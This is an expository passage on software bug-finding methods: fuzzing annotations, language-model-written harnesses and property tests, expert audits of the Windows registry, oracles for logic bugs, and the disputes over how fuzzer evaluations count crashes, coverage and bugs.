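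For someone who can read the code, the most useful hint may be a single line. Before *IJON* (2020), by Aschermann and colleagues, an analyst could do little to help a stuck fuzzer except add seeds or a dictionary. IJON lets them mark which parts of the program state matter. Consider a game in which the player walks through a maze. The same few lines of code handle every step, so a fuzzer soon covers them all and then discards an input that has nearly reached the exit. An analyst could add this, where `x` and `y` are the player's position and both are below 1,000:

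```
ijon_map_set(1000 * x + y);
```

Each new square now counts as new coverage, so the fuzzer keeps the input that reached it and continues from there. According to the project's repository, *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, a fuzzer with such annotations can play and solve levels of Super Mario Bros.

An annotation on FFmpeg's slice counter might likewise have led a fuzzer towards slice 65,535. But someone would first have had to think the counter worth watching, and by then they would nearly have found the bug by hand. Paliath, Trickel and colleagues object in *SandPuppy* that IJON requires a person to read, understand and annotate the code, and they built a tool that automatically picks which variables to watch.

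### Harnesses written by language models

Language models can now do much of this preparation. Google began using them to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz in 2023. The model gets the source of the function to test, the relevant type definitions, code that calls the function, and existing unit tests. It drafts a harness, fixes any compilation errors, runs the harness briefly to catch obvious mistakes, and assesses whether later crashes come from bugs in the library.

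By November 2024 this had increased coverage in 272 projects by more than 370,000 lines in total. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The new harnesses found 26 vulnerabilities, including the OpenSSL bug that had probably been there for two decades. Another was in a cJSON function for which a person had already written a harness. A second harness for the same function can still be useful because it can call the function with different settings.

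Google's list of bugs found this way had grown to only 30 by June 2026, but other groups have had quicker results. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes a two-week effort in the spring of 2026 that generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries used by Chrome. The group reported 30 vulnerabilities, and developers had confirmed 16 at the time of writing. While preparing for the effort, the group repaired some broken harnesses and found a 25-year-old bug in OpenSSL that one of the harnesses had been masking.

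CERT Polska's system uses a model to supervise the whole fuzzing campaign. If a harness crashes immediately, reaches no code or stops making progress too early, the model rewrites it. The system has found vulnerabilities in Oracle's VirtualBox and in ModSecurity, which filters web traffic. CERT Polska's engineers still wrote the procedure that the model follows, and they attribute the system's reliability to the limits this procedure sets. Kilian and Ingram say that in OSS-Fuzz, maintainers still have to look after their harnesses.

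To write a good harness, a model has to work out how to use the library, so the campaign still depends on that knowledge, but nobody on the project needs to have it. Much of it still comes from people, because the model learns the correct order of calls from tests and other code that people wrote.

### Properties inferred by a language model

Stating a property seems harder to automate than writing a harness, because it requires deciding what the program should do. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to do this. The agent read a module's code and documentation, proposed properties, then wrote and ran tests for them. If a test failed, it considered whether the code or the test was wrong before reporting a bug. Its instructions were to test only properties with explicit support in the code's documentation,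 its comments or the way other code used it.

The agent went through 933 modules from 100 Python packages and produced 984 bug reports at a cost of $5,474. Judging a report with certainty takes expertise in the package concerned, and the team did not review all 984. The model scored the reports, and two team members judged each of 50 drawn at random from the top-scoring 80%. They concluded that 56% were valid bugs and 32% were both valid and worth reporting. With only 50 reports, the true rate of valid bugs could plausibly be from 42% to 70%, and the two judges often disagreed at first. The sample also left out the lowest-scoring fifth. If every report in that fifth was wrong, the overall rate would be about 45%, and each valid bug would have cost about $12 instead of the $9.93 the team calculated.

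Ranking helped a lot. After the team wrote a stricter scoring guide, the model gave full marks to 21 reports, of which 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

Few of the bugs they describe would have crashed anything. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which produces only positive numbers. The agent checked whether the function's results were positive and found negative ones. A function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service was supposed to split a dictionary into pieces, but it kept returning the first piece. The agent found this by putting the pieces back together and comparing the result with the original. Developers accepted fixes for both bugs, but the agent's fix for NumPy was wrong, and the researchers had to trace the error to a subtraction that lost precision.

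In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Claude's worst mistakes were about what developers intended their code to do. It reported that a date library's `easter()` function sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was deliberate, because the function can give the date in the Julian calendar, where the days fall differently. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues concede that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct. For a second round with a newer model, they paid three experts to check the most serious reports, which took an average of an hour per bug, and dropped any report that one of the three doubted.

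A model can also write properties for a fuzzer to test. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a blog post, describes CODE-AUGUR, a 2026 system from the National University of Singapore. When the system's model judges code safe, it must write the reason into the program as an assertion. A fuzzer then tries to make the assertion fail and is rewarded for getting close to a failure.

In GPSD, which processes satellite positioning data, the model wrote an assertion that the number of visible satellites must stay below the size of the array that holds them. The maintainers had fixed an overflow by limiting one loop, and the sanitizers reported nothing further. The assertion still failed, because about ten other parts of the program were copying unchecked numbers into the same variable. CODE-AUGUR has found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, but most of its assertions are simple limits like this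 one. If the model misinterprets the purpose of the code, its assertions will enforce the wrong behavior.

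## Flaws found mainly by expert reading

No program should write outside its own memory, so a sanitizer can enforce this rule in a video decoder or a database without any information about what the program is for. But a rule like "only the owner may delete this file" is specific to one program, and someone has to give a tool that rule before it can detect a violation. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, calls rules like memory safety universal properties, and rules like "every voter can only vote once" arbitrary properties.

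Suppose programmers forget to make a file server check who owns a file before deleting it. When someone other than the owner asks to delete a file, the server runs the same instructions as it would for the owner, so neither sanitizers nor coverage feedback reveals the bug. To detect it, a tool would need information about who owns the file and who sent the request, along with the rule that only the owner may delete it. An expert reading the deletion code can notice that the check is missing.

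This difference also affects which bugs people look for. When Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic searched open-source projects with a language model in early 2026, they concentrated on memory corruption because it is easy to confirm with crashes and sanitizers. Totals of confirmed bugs probably undercount logic bugs for the same reason.

A memory error can also be a late symptom of a logic bug. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, cite a post by the developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, who found that most of the engine's vulnerabilities are logic bugs that an attacker can turn into memory corruption, and that few are memory corruption to begin with.

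### Five kinds of flaw

Four of the following examples come from the Windows registry, the database in which Windows and its applications keep settings, passwords and permissions. Mateusz Jurczyk, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, found these four flaws by studying the Windows kernel's code. The registry stores its data in keys, which work like folders, and values, which work like files. When a program opens a key, it receives a handle that carries certain rights, and it uses this handle for later operations.

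**Missing authorisation.** Deleting a Windows registry key normally requires the DELETE right. Jurczyk (2025) describes a mistake that let a program delete certain system-wide keys with only the rights to read them and set their values. Windows carried out the deletion normally, so there was no failure to detect. Jurczyk suggests that a fuzzing harness could check after each operation whether the handle's rights allowed it. Someone would first have to list the rights each operation needs, and the harness would have to use registry virtualization, the compatibility feature that contained the mistake.

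Transactions in the Windows registry had a design flaw. A transaction is a group of changes that should either all take effect or all fail. If the registry ran out of space halfway through one, Windows had no good way to undo the changes it had already made. It reported success anyway and retried the rest every 30 seconds. Microsoft could not fix this without a complete redesign, so it removed much of the code and switched to a newer transaction system. A tool could have caught the flaw by filling the registry's storage, committing a transaction and checking whether all the changes were there. The documentation already stated the all-or-nothing rule, but a tester would have had to think of running out of space partway through a transaction.

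**Misuse of cryptography.** Sony's PlayStation 3 was designed to run only software with Sony's digital signature. Each signature consisted of two numbers, *r* and *s*, and making one required a secret number *k* that should have been new and random every time. The value of *r* depends only on *k*, and *s* is:

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

Here *h* is a number calculated from the software and *d* is Sony's private key. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed public number. In 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had used the same *k* repeatedly. Two signatures then have the same *r*, and subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key:

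*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

With *k* known, the first equation gives *d*, and anyone who has *d* can sign software as Sony. Sony's signatures were all valid, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the flaw. A tool would have needed a check that no two signatures shared an *r*, which is trivial to write for someone who knows how the signatures work.

Some flaws arise from how components interact. Windows has a few predefined handles that stand for the top levels of the registry. An attacker who controlled a registry file could make Windows return one of these when a program opened an ordinary key. This undocumented behavior was harmful only if an important program relied on getting the right key. One Windows service did rely on this when it opened a key belonging to each logged-in user and loosened the permissions on everything beneath it. An attacker could redirect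 the service to a system-wide key and gain full access to that key.

The service's code was reasonable if opening a user's key always returned that key. To catch the flaw, a tool would have had to run the service and the registry together and check that opening a key in a user's file never gave access to a key outside that file. Jurczyk had helped discover a similar attack in 2010, which presumably made this one easier to recognise.

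One flaw depended on timing. Windows checks a program's rights when it opens a registry key, and container software can lay one set of keys over another. An attacker could open a combined key and wait for a system component to create a key underneath with secret values and stricter permissions. The attacker's existing handle could then give access to those values. To find this flaw, a tool would have had to produce these events in the right order and check the permissions again when the values were read.

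Some rare faults are hard to trigger even when people know about them. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, quotes SQLite's developers on a bug in resetting the database's log. They had never been able to reproduce it organically and had to add code to SQLite to force the conditions that trigger it.

### Twenty months in the Windows registry

Jurczyk's audit began when he needed file formats to test a coverage-guided fuzzer he was building for the Windows kernel. One was the hive, the type of file that stores registry data. Any program can have the kernel load a hive, so a mistake in the loading code could let an ordinary user take control of the computer.

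In the first post of a series on the registry, Jurczyk (2024) describes a fuzzer that flipped bits in a hive, corrected the hash in its header, loaded it and performed a few simple operations, such as listing its keys. The fuzzer found one vulnerability. While tracing the cause, he concluded that random changes were much more likely to make a hive unusable than to cause an interesting memory error. He also saw that the code was over 30 years old, written in C, and much more complicated than he had imagined. He put the fuzzer aside and read the code from May 2022 to December 2023.

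Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows registry's source code or a specification of the hive format, so Jurczyk had to reconstruct the logic from the compiled kernel. In a later post, he recommends collecting forgotten documentation, out-of-print books and old open-source code, because researchers can learn from them both how a design works and why developers chose it (Jurczyk, 2024).

Documentation was useful but not always right. Microsoft gives the maximum length of a key's name as 255 characters, and the rest of the registry code relies on a limit of about that size. But until October 2022, the kernel would load a hive containing names of up to 1,040 characters. Jurczyk concludes that researchers have to check even the most basic assumptions against the code.

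Some rules were not written down. Jurczyk found three ways for a program in a container to reach the main system's registry, but he could not tell whether Microsoft regarded the container's separation from the main system as a security boundary. Another researcher, James Forshaw, had already asked Microsoft, which decided after much discussion to treat such escapes as vulnerabilities if they didn't require administrator rights. Until then, nobody could have given a tool a definite rule to check.

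Microsoft assigned 44 CVEs to the problems in 39 of Jurczyk's reports. It fixed another six from a batch of 20 reports about problems with low or unclear impact, for a total of 50. Jurczyk rated 18 of the 50 easy to exploit, 10 moderate and 22 hard. The total had reached 53 by May 2025. The abstract of his 2024 talk at Recon, a security conference, says the bugs ranged from "greppable" ones, which a text search can locate, to deeply hidden logic flaws, so not all of them required deep understanding.

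### Why the registry fuzzer found so little

Many of the registry bugs were memory errors, such as uses of freed memory, which are wrong in any program. So the lack of a program-specific rule can't be the only reason the fuzzer missed them. Jurczyk gives four reasons why it did.

The available seed files were too simple. Windows allows keys to be nested 512 levels deep, but most hives on a real computer go no deeper than ten. Windows had also written all these files, so they contained none of the odd structures that the kernel would accept but never produce.

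Flipping bits could not make up for this. To turn an ordinary key into a valid link to another key, for example, a fuzzer must set a flag, remove all the key's values, and add one that has a particular name and type and contains a full registry path. Random changes have effectively no chance of doing all this together.

Most of the bugs also appeared only after a specific sequence of operations on a bad file, often involving transactions, virtualization or layered keys. The simple harness used few of these features.

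Finally, the kernel could enter a dangerous state without crashing. Suppose three keys share a record of who may use them. Windows counts the keys using the record and frees the record when the count reaches zero. If a bug makes the count two instead of three, deleting two of the keys frees the record while the third still uses it. Nothing visible happens until other data overwrites the record and an operation on the third key uses it.

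Windows has a testing feature that detects misuse of ordinary kernel memory, much as AddressSanitizer does for other programs, but it has no equivalent for hives, which manage their own memory. Windows also repairs inconsistent hives when it loads them, which makes the computer more reliable but can erase evidence of a bug. Jurczyk suggests using this repair code to detect bugs. After each test, the harness would reload the hive and report a bug if Windows had changed anything.

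The fuzzer found one vulnerability and the audit found more than 50, but these counts are weak evidence of how the methods would compare with equal effort. The fuzzer was basic, and reading the code took most of two years. Jurczyk describes how to build a much better fuzzer but leaves open whether building it would be a better use of time than reading the code.

### Building an oracle for one rule

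Developers of automated tools can reply that once someone has stated a rule, a fuzzer can test it on millions of inputs. Drescher (2026), in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, applies this idea to site isolation, a browser defence that handles each website in a separate restricted process. A central process records which process belongs to which site. A mistake in this record can let one site steal another's cookies, the small files that often keep a user logged in.

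Such a mistake is hard to recognise from the browser's output, so Drescher's team added small patches inside the browser to check rules that should hold in every run. They made two oracles, a "leak sanitizer" and a "process sanitizer", and combined them with a fuzzer that focuses on navigation and communication between sites. The system found four bugs in Chrome and Firefox.

A known bug can suggest a rule to check. After developers fixed PHP2Shell, a pair of vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP, Bergmann (2026), in *The wrong crash*, turned what the two had in common into an automatic check. The check looks for anything that still points into a request's memory after PHP has finished handling that request. Two weeks after the fixes, a test of another known bug crashed in an unexpected place, and the check identified the variable responsible. The crash revealed a new vulnerability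 with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

Whether a fuzzer catches a plain wrong answer can also depend on its oracle. A version of Rust's regular-expression library, which searches text for patterns, returned only `b` in a case where it should have matched the whole text `zabb`. A generic fuzzer had missed this bug because it could not tell that the answer was wrong. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) describes writing a new fuzzer that found a different bug in the same version and then this one. *Finding Bugs* calls this very weak evidence because matklad already knew what to look for, though the extra bug strengthens it a little.

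Each of these oracles found only a few bugs and checks only the rule that someone thought to write down. But developers can rerun them on every later version, whereas an audit's conclusions go out of date as the code changes.

Park and Yun use past bugs to find new ones without writing an oracle for each rule. Their system, AFuzz, prompts a language-model agent to work out the cause of an old bug, suggest where else the same cause might apply, and write a test to confirm each suggestion. AFuzz, despite its name, relies on the agent's reasoning to direct the search rather than on random mutation.

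In one old V8 bug, a compiler stored a count in only 16 bits, as FFmpeg did with its slice numbers. AFuzz found the same mistake in another of V8's compilers, where the count was the number of branches leading to one point in a program. A single branching instruction can have at most 65,520 targets, and the 16-bit limit is 65,535, so one instruction cannot overflow the count. The agent used two instructions with 33,000 targets each, and the total of 66,000 wrapped around to 464. Later stages of the compiler could then access memory outside the intended area.

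V8's developers had written an assertion to catch this overflow, but the released version of the browser leaves such assertions out. A fuzzer testing a version with the assertion could have used it to detect the overflow, but would still have had to produce the two huge instructions. The old bug's test program would have been a poor starting point because it was in JavaScript and the new bug required WebAssembly, a different language that browsers run.

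In about a month, AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, including three duplicates. Four of the 40 were vulnerabilities that earned a total of $35,000 in rewards. Using the same set of past V8 bugs, it found 19 more bugs in the engines of Firefox and Safari, including one duplicate. The team could afford to process only about 750 of its 3,146 past bugs. The method also needs a public record of past bugs, which closed-source programs usually lack.

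### Anthropic's comparison of four methods

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. The test set was 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in SQLite, the compression libraries zstd and brotli, and the image library image-png. The methods were:

- **Code review:** an agent reads the source code and looks for flaws.
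- **Informal proof:** the model tries to prove that the code is correct and treats any step that fails as a possible bug.
- **Symbolic execution:** the model uses a tool that solves for inputs.
- **Fuzzing:** the model writes checks for a fuzzer to test.

*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran each method three times on each bug. When they told the model, Mythos 5, which rule the bug broke, informal proof found all 21 bugs, code review found 20, symbolic execution found 13 and fuzzing found one. Without the rule, code review found the most, with 11, and informal proof found eight.

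Not having the rule was clearly a large part of the problem, since withholding it reduced the number of bugs found by nearly half for code review and by more than half for informal proof. But fuzzing found only one bug even when the model had the rule, which suggests that a missing rule was not the only obstacle. The model still had to turn the rule into a working check, and the fuzzer had to generate an input that violated the rule. SQLite and the compression libraries have also been fuzzed for years, so the remaining bugs may be ones that fuzzers are unlikely to reach.

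With only 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and eight is too small to show that code review is better than informal proof. Without being given the rule, the older Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov notes that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs, which could account for part of that improvement.

The models found 316 other bugs in the old versions of these projects. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed. Nobody had reported the other 127, so the models can't have found them by remembering earlier reports. Anthropic is reporting them to developers.

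The researchers also used informal proof to find more than 100 errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs, called eBPF programs, before letting them run inside the kernel. In one error, present since 2020, the checker correctly established that a 64-bit pointer was not null, but applied this conclusion to a comparison of only 32 bits. Those bits can all be zero even when the whole pointer isn't. The checker therefore allowed a dangerous memory read, which a local user could exploit to gain higher privileges.

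Code review found a flaw in a macOS helper program that let any local user change who owned system files and take full control of the computer. It also found a timing flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips. An attacker could replace the firmware after Caliptra had verified it but before the chip loaded it.

The researchers also asked Claude to prove that Rust's compiler rejects unsafe memory use in ordinary code, and it found several dozen counterexamples. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line example. The program takes a reference to an element of a two-dimensional array, then frees the element's data while still calculating the second index. The compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years. Miri, a tool that detects invalid memory use in Rust, reports the error when it runs the program, so a general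 oracle was available and the difficult part was thinking of the program. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked experienced Rust developers to check the example before reporting it.

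## How bug-finding tools are measured and why the results are disputed

In Anthropic's comparison of four methods, the researchers knew in advance which 21 bugs they were looking for, so they could count how many each method found. Most fuzzing experiments have no such list. A fuzzer produces a folder of crashing inputs, and someone has to work out how many bugs caused them. That count determines the fuzzer's bug yield, the number of distinct, confirmed bugs a method finds for a stated effort. The yield also depends on how long the fuzzer ran, which seeds it started from, how many times the testers repeated the run, and which programs they tested. Changing any of these can change which fuzzer appears better.

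### From crashes to bugs

Some crashes don't happen again when a tester reruns the same input. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a major difficulty in picking out which of AFL++'s crashes and hangs are reproducible.

Testers have to group the crashes that share a cause. AFL does this by coverage, counting a crash as "unique" if the run includes an edge that no earlier crash included, or lacks an edge that every earlier crash included. Two inputs that take different branches to the same faulty line can therefore count as two crashes.

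Another method compares stack traces. A stack trace lists the functions that were active when the program crashed, starting with the most recent, then the function that called it, and so on. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, explain the problem with an example much like this one:

```
f calls format
g calls format
h calls trim
format damages a piece of text, then calls prepare
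trim damages a piece of text, then calls prepare
prepare calls output
output crashes on damaged text
```

There are two bugs here, one in `format` and one in `trim`, and three ways to reach a crash:

| Starting function | Stack trace |
|---|---|
| `f` | `output`, `prepare`, `format`, `f` |
| `g` | `output`, `prepare`, `format`, `g` |
| `h` | `output`, `prepare`, `trim`, `h` |

A tester who compares only the first two functions in each trace will count one bug, because all three traces begin the same way. Comparing three functions gives the correct count of two. Comparing four gives a count of three, because the mistake in `format` is counted once for `f` and again for `g`. If 20 functions called `format`, that one mistake would count as 20 bugs. Testers often compare between three and five functions, but no number is right for every program.

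Klees and colleagues measured how much crash counts overstate the number of bugs in cxxfilt, a small utility that decodes names in compiled C++ programs. AFL and AFLFast had produced about 57,000 crashing inputs that were unique by AFL's rule. The team built 812 versions of cxxfilt from its later history and ran every input on each one. If a developer's change stopped an input from crashing the program, the team assigned that input to the bug the change had fixed. Nine bugs caused nearly all the crashes. Grouping the inputs by the first three functions in the stack trace gave 595 groups, or about 66 for each bug.

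Counting unique crashes can distort comparisons between fuzzers because it doesn't inflate every fuzzer's total equally. On cxxfilt, AFLFast found far more unique crashes than AFL, but its lead in actual bugs was small enough to be due to chance. Stack traces can also hide bugs, since about 16% of them occurred with more than one bug. One of the nine bugs had only two inputs that triggered it, and both produced traces that also occurred with other bugs. A tester who kept one input for each trace could have discarded both and missed the bug.

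### Seeds, running time and repetition

Klees and colleagues also reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing from 2012 to 2018 and found problems in every evaluation. For example, 17 of the papers didn't report how many times each fuzzer was run, which probably means once. The team then compared AFL with AFLFast, using more than 50,000 CPU-hours, to find out whether such problems could lead to wrong conclusions.

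Comparing two fuzzers by a single run of each can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which is better. On nm, a utility that lists the names in a compiled program, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs of each, AFLFast's median count was nearly three times AFL's.

The seed made an even bigger difference. These are the median numbers of unique crashes after 24 hours:

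| Program and seed | AFL without coverage feedback | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| nm, empty file | Not reported | 448 | 1,239 |
| nm, valid file | Not reported | 23 | 24 |
| FFmpeg, empty file | 0 | 382.5 | 369.5 |
| FFmpeg, valid video | 5,000 | 102 | 129 |

AFLFast's developers evaluated it with an empty seed, and Klees and colleagues confirmed its advantage over AFL on binutils under that condition. With a valid seed, the advantage on nm disappeared. On FFmpeg with a valid seed, blind fuzzing produced about 50 times as many crashes as AFL, though this doesn't show that it found more bugs.

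The ranking can also change during a run. When the fuzzers tested nm starting from three existing files, AFLFast led after six hours, with a median of four crashes to AFL's zero. After 24 hours AFL led, with 14 to AFLFast's eight. Both differences were statistically significant. (The paper's introduction gives the opposite order, but its detailed results and graph show this one.) In eleven of the 32 papers, the experiments ran for less than five or six hours.

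Researchers usually use the Mann-Whitney test to check whether a difference between fuzzers could be due to chance. It ranks all the runs together and tests whether one fuzzer's runs tend to rank higher. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, point out that this test is useless with three runs of each fuzzer. Suppose one fuzzer covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 branches and the other 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. There are 20 ways to divide six ranks equally between two fuzzers, and in two of them one fuzzer takes the top three places. Two equally good fuzzers would therefore produce a result this one-sided 10% of the time, above the usual 5% limit for significance.

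Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, estimate how many runs are enough. If *q* is the chance that a random run of the better fuzzer beats a random run of the other, their formula amounts to:

*n* ≈ 1.8 / (*q* − 0.5)²

Here *n* is the number of runs each fuzzer needs for a 95% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive. Each fuzzer needs 20 runs if the better one wins 80% of the time, and 180 if it wins 60% of the time.

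Two runs of AFL++ can differ even when they use the same random numbers. AFL++ gives more attempts to inputs that run quickly, so a tiny difference in timing can change which input it picks next and make the runs diverge. With standard settings, the number of inputs AFL++ ran on SQLite in 23 hours varied from 77 million to 1.6 billion.

Zhang and colleagues also examined nine experiments from 2021 that compared the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs. Only one program had the same coverage ranking in all nine experiments. This is a strict test, because a single swap between two nearly tied fuzzers is enough to fail it. But some changes were large, with one fuzzer placing second in one experiment and ninth in another.

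More runs would help, but they are expensive. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) describes running nine fuzzers on 18 programs, with 20 runs of 72 hours for each combination:

9 × 18 × 20 × 72 = 233,280 CPU-hours

One processor core would take almost 27 years to do this.

### Attempts to reproduce published results

Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 to see whether researchers had followed the advice of Klees and colleagues. In 63% of the papers, the researchers used no statistical test, and in 55% they ran at least one experiment fewer than ten times. Half the papers didn't disclose the seeds. Running times had improved, and most papers included an experiment of at least 24 hours.

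The team then tried to reproduce parts of eight papers and could not fully support their claims. They had picked papers whose experiments caught their attention during the review, so the eight are probably worse than average. Five of them involved measurements that the team could compare directly:

| Fuzzer | Original claim or measurement | Result on re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| MemLock | Many more unique crashes than AFL | Three bugs on three programs; AFL found four |
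| DARWIN | Highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs | Highest on 4 of 18 |
| FuzzJIT | 16–33% more coverage than Fuzzilli | 2–12% less |
| EcoFuzz | More paths than its competitors on three programs | Less branch coverage than AFL on all three |
| FishFuzz | 8.44% more edges than AFL++ on cxxfilt | 1.69% more |

The causes differed. FishFuzz used a build of the program that recorded edges inside the sanitizer's checks as well as in the program itself. Its developers measured every fuzzer's coverage on this build, although only FishFuzz had kept inputs for reaching those extra edges. DARWIN adjusts its mutations by a process modelled on evolution. When Schloegel and colleagues replaced this process with random choices, coverage did not change significantly.

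Schloegel and colleagues suspect that FuzzJIT's developers compared it with an outdated version of Fuzzilli. They could not check the developers' count of 33 new bugs because the FuzzJIT paper didn't specify the engine versions or computing resources. The count could still be right, since FuzzJIT's oracle for JIT errors can reveal more bugs without increasing coverage.

Counting bugs that developers have confirmed should be more reliable, but many researchers count CVEs instead. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs claimed in 35 papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 145 of them (43%) and ignored 69, and another 37 were invalid. The other 88 were still confidential, so outsiders could not check them. Six of MemLock's CVEs referred to a single bug, and one maintainer called such entries "fuzzer fake CVEs".

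### Planted bugs, old bugs and coverage

A benchmark, a standard set of test programs, would make results easier to compare. One benchmark, LAVA-M, consists of real programs with artificial bugs added, so the tester knows how many bugs there are and which one caused each crash. Each bug crashes the program when an otherwise unused part of the input contains a particular value.

But finding these bugs mostly requires finding magic values, so a fuzzer that copies values from comparisons has a large advantage. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) cites an experiment in which techniques that follow a simple pattern found every bug in LAVA-M. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) reports that later versions of the LAVA tool plant harder bugs that still differ a lot from real ones. Even so, 26 of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed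 used LAVA-M, more than any other benchmark.

*Magma* (2020) introduced a benchmark that uses real bugs instead. Its developers took publicly fixed vulnerabilities and put them back into recent versions of the programs. These bugs are more realistic, but someone had to find each of them first. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) illustrates the resulting bias with a hypothetical program that reads data in JSON, a common text format. All the program's known bugs come from a fuzzer that produces random characters, so most of them are in the code that parses JSON. A benchmark made from these bugs would favour fuzzers that test the parser over one that generates valid JSON and tests the rest of the program. A comparison between fuzzers and human auditors would have the same problem if fuzzers alone, or auditors alone, had found all the old bugs.

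In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman note that several old bugs in one program can interfere with each other. The people who prepare a benchmark may also write an explicit check for each bug, and finding the bug then means reaching a particular branch.

Google's FuzzBench compares fuzzers mainly by code coverage rather than by the bugs they find. Coverage is easy to measure even when no fuzzer finds a bug, but on some programs it hardly distinguishes between fuzzers. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023), which used FuzzBench, every fuzzer scored within 2% of the best one on the image library libjpeg.

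Böhme and colleagues tested whether the fuzzer that covers the most code also finds the most bugs. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each for 23 hours, without choosing the bugs in advance. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports. Software reduced these to 409 apparent bugs, and two engineers removed duplicates by hand, leaving 235.

As a fuzzer covered more of a program, it also found more bugs, with an average correlation of about 0.91, where 1 means that the two always rise together. But the correlation between the fuzzers' rankings by branch coverage and by bugs found was only about 0.50. Both results are possible because a fuzzer can gain more coverage than another but find fewer bugs. Suppose fuzzers A and B both start at 8,000 branches and one bug. A reaches 9,000 branches and three bugs, while B reaches 9,500 branches and two bugs. Coverage and bugs rise together for each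 fuzzer, but B ranks first on coverage and A ranks first on bugs.

When two fuzzers had statistically significant differences in both coverage and bugs found, the two measures usually gave different rankings on 10% to 20% of programs. Coverage is therefore a fairly good guide when the differences are clear, but a poor way to rank ten similar fuzzers. Bug counts are noisy too. Ranking fuzzers by how many bugs they found and ranking them by how soon they found their first bug gave results with a correlation of only 0.67.

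### Six years of AFL++

*A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) tested whether published improvements are real and add up to fuzzers that are much better than those of a few years ago. In 645,000 CPU-hours of experiments, about 74 years on one core, some techniques produced gains on their own, but overall progress in reaching new code had largely stalled. The same plateau appeared in Fuzzilli and in LibAFL, a toolkit for building fuzzers.

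In *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing* (2026), a dissertation apparently based on the same experiments, Schiller reports that AFL++ did not improve consistently over six years and that some versions performed worse than earlier ones.

Part of the reason is that AFL++ has adopted little of the academic work that extends it or AFL. The researchers found 60 such papers among the 405 they surveyed from 2018 to 2024. The main obstacles to adoption were results that others could not reproduce, dependence on complicated outside software, and small practical benefits.

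The plateau is strong evidence that coverage has stopped improving much, but weaker evidence that bug-finding has. Some test programs may have little reachable code left to cover. In the data that Zhang and colleagues examined, for example, five fuzzers each covered an average of between 638 and 641 regions of a JSON library. Böhme and colleagues found that bug counts rose exponentially as coverage increased, so a small gain in coverage late in a run can bring many more bugs. An experiment that changes only the fuzzer also can't measure the benefit of better harnesses or oracles.

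Schiller found that a simple change, restarting the fuzzer periodically to reset its search, helped it explore more of the program and find more bugs. Klees and colleagues had suggested trying this in 2018, after noticing that no single run found all nine bugs in cxxfilt.

### Whether the bugs matter

Even a correct bug count gives a harmless bug the same weight as a disastrous one. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, measured how much miscompilation bugs affect ordinary software. They took a sample of bugs that four fuzzers had found in Clang/LLVM and that developers had since fixed, and studied how these bugs affected the compilation of 309 Debian Linux packages totaling more than 10 million lines of code.

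Almost half the fuzzers' bugs changed the compiled code of at least one package, but usually only a very small part of it. When the team ran the test suites of all the affected packages, only two tests failed. This may underestimate the harm, because a package's tests cover only some of its possible inputs. The team also examined 18 bugs that had come from users or from formal verification. A smaller share of these changed any package's compiled code, and they caused one test failure. The fuzzers' bugs rarely mattered to these packages, but they seemed to matter at least as much as the other 18.

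Alperen Keles, who has worked on software testing for six years, filed more than 500 bug reports in about a month in 2026. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026), he wonders whether bugs that billions of users have never encountered are worth fixing. He personally reviewed as many reports as he could, and maintainers questioned only once whether the behaviour he reported was a bug. But he fears he may be partly responsible for delaying version 19 of the PostgreSQL database.

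Keles's main concern is that checking a bug is much easier than fixing it. A short example is often enough to confirm that the program gives the wrong answer, but the fix may range from one line to several hundred, and a hasty fix may leave related bugs in place. A bug yield that counts only the tester's effort leaves out the work of fixing the bugs. Keles recommends testing during development and being more selective about which old bugs to report and fix.

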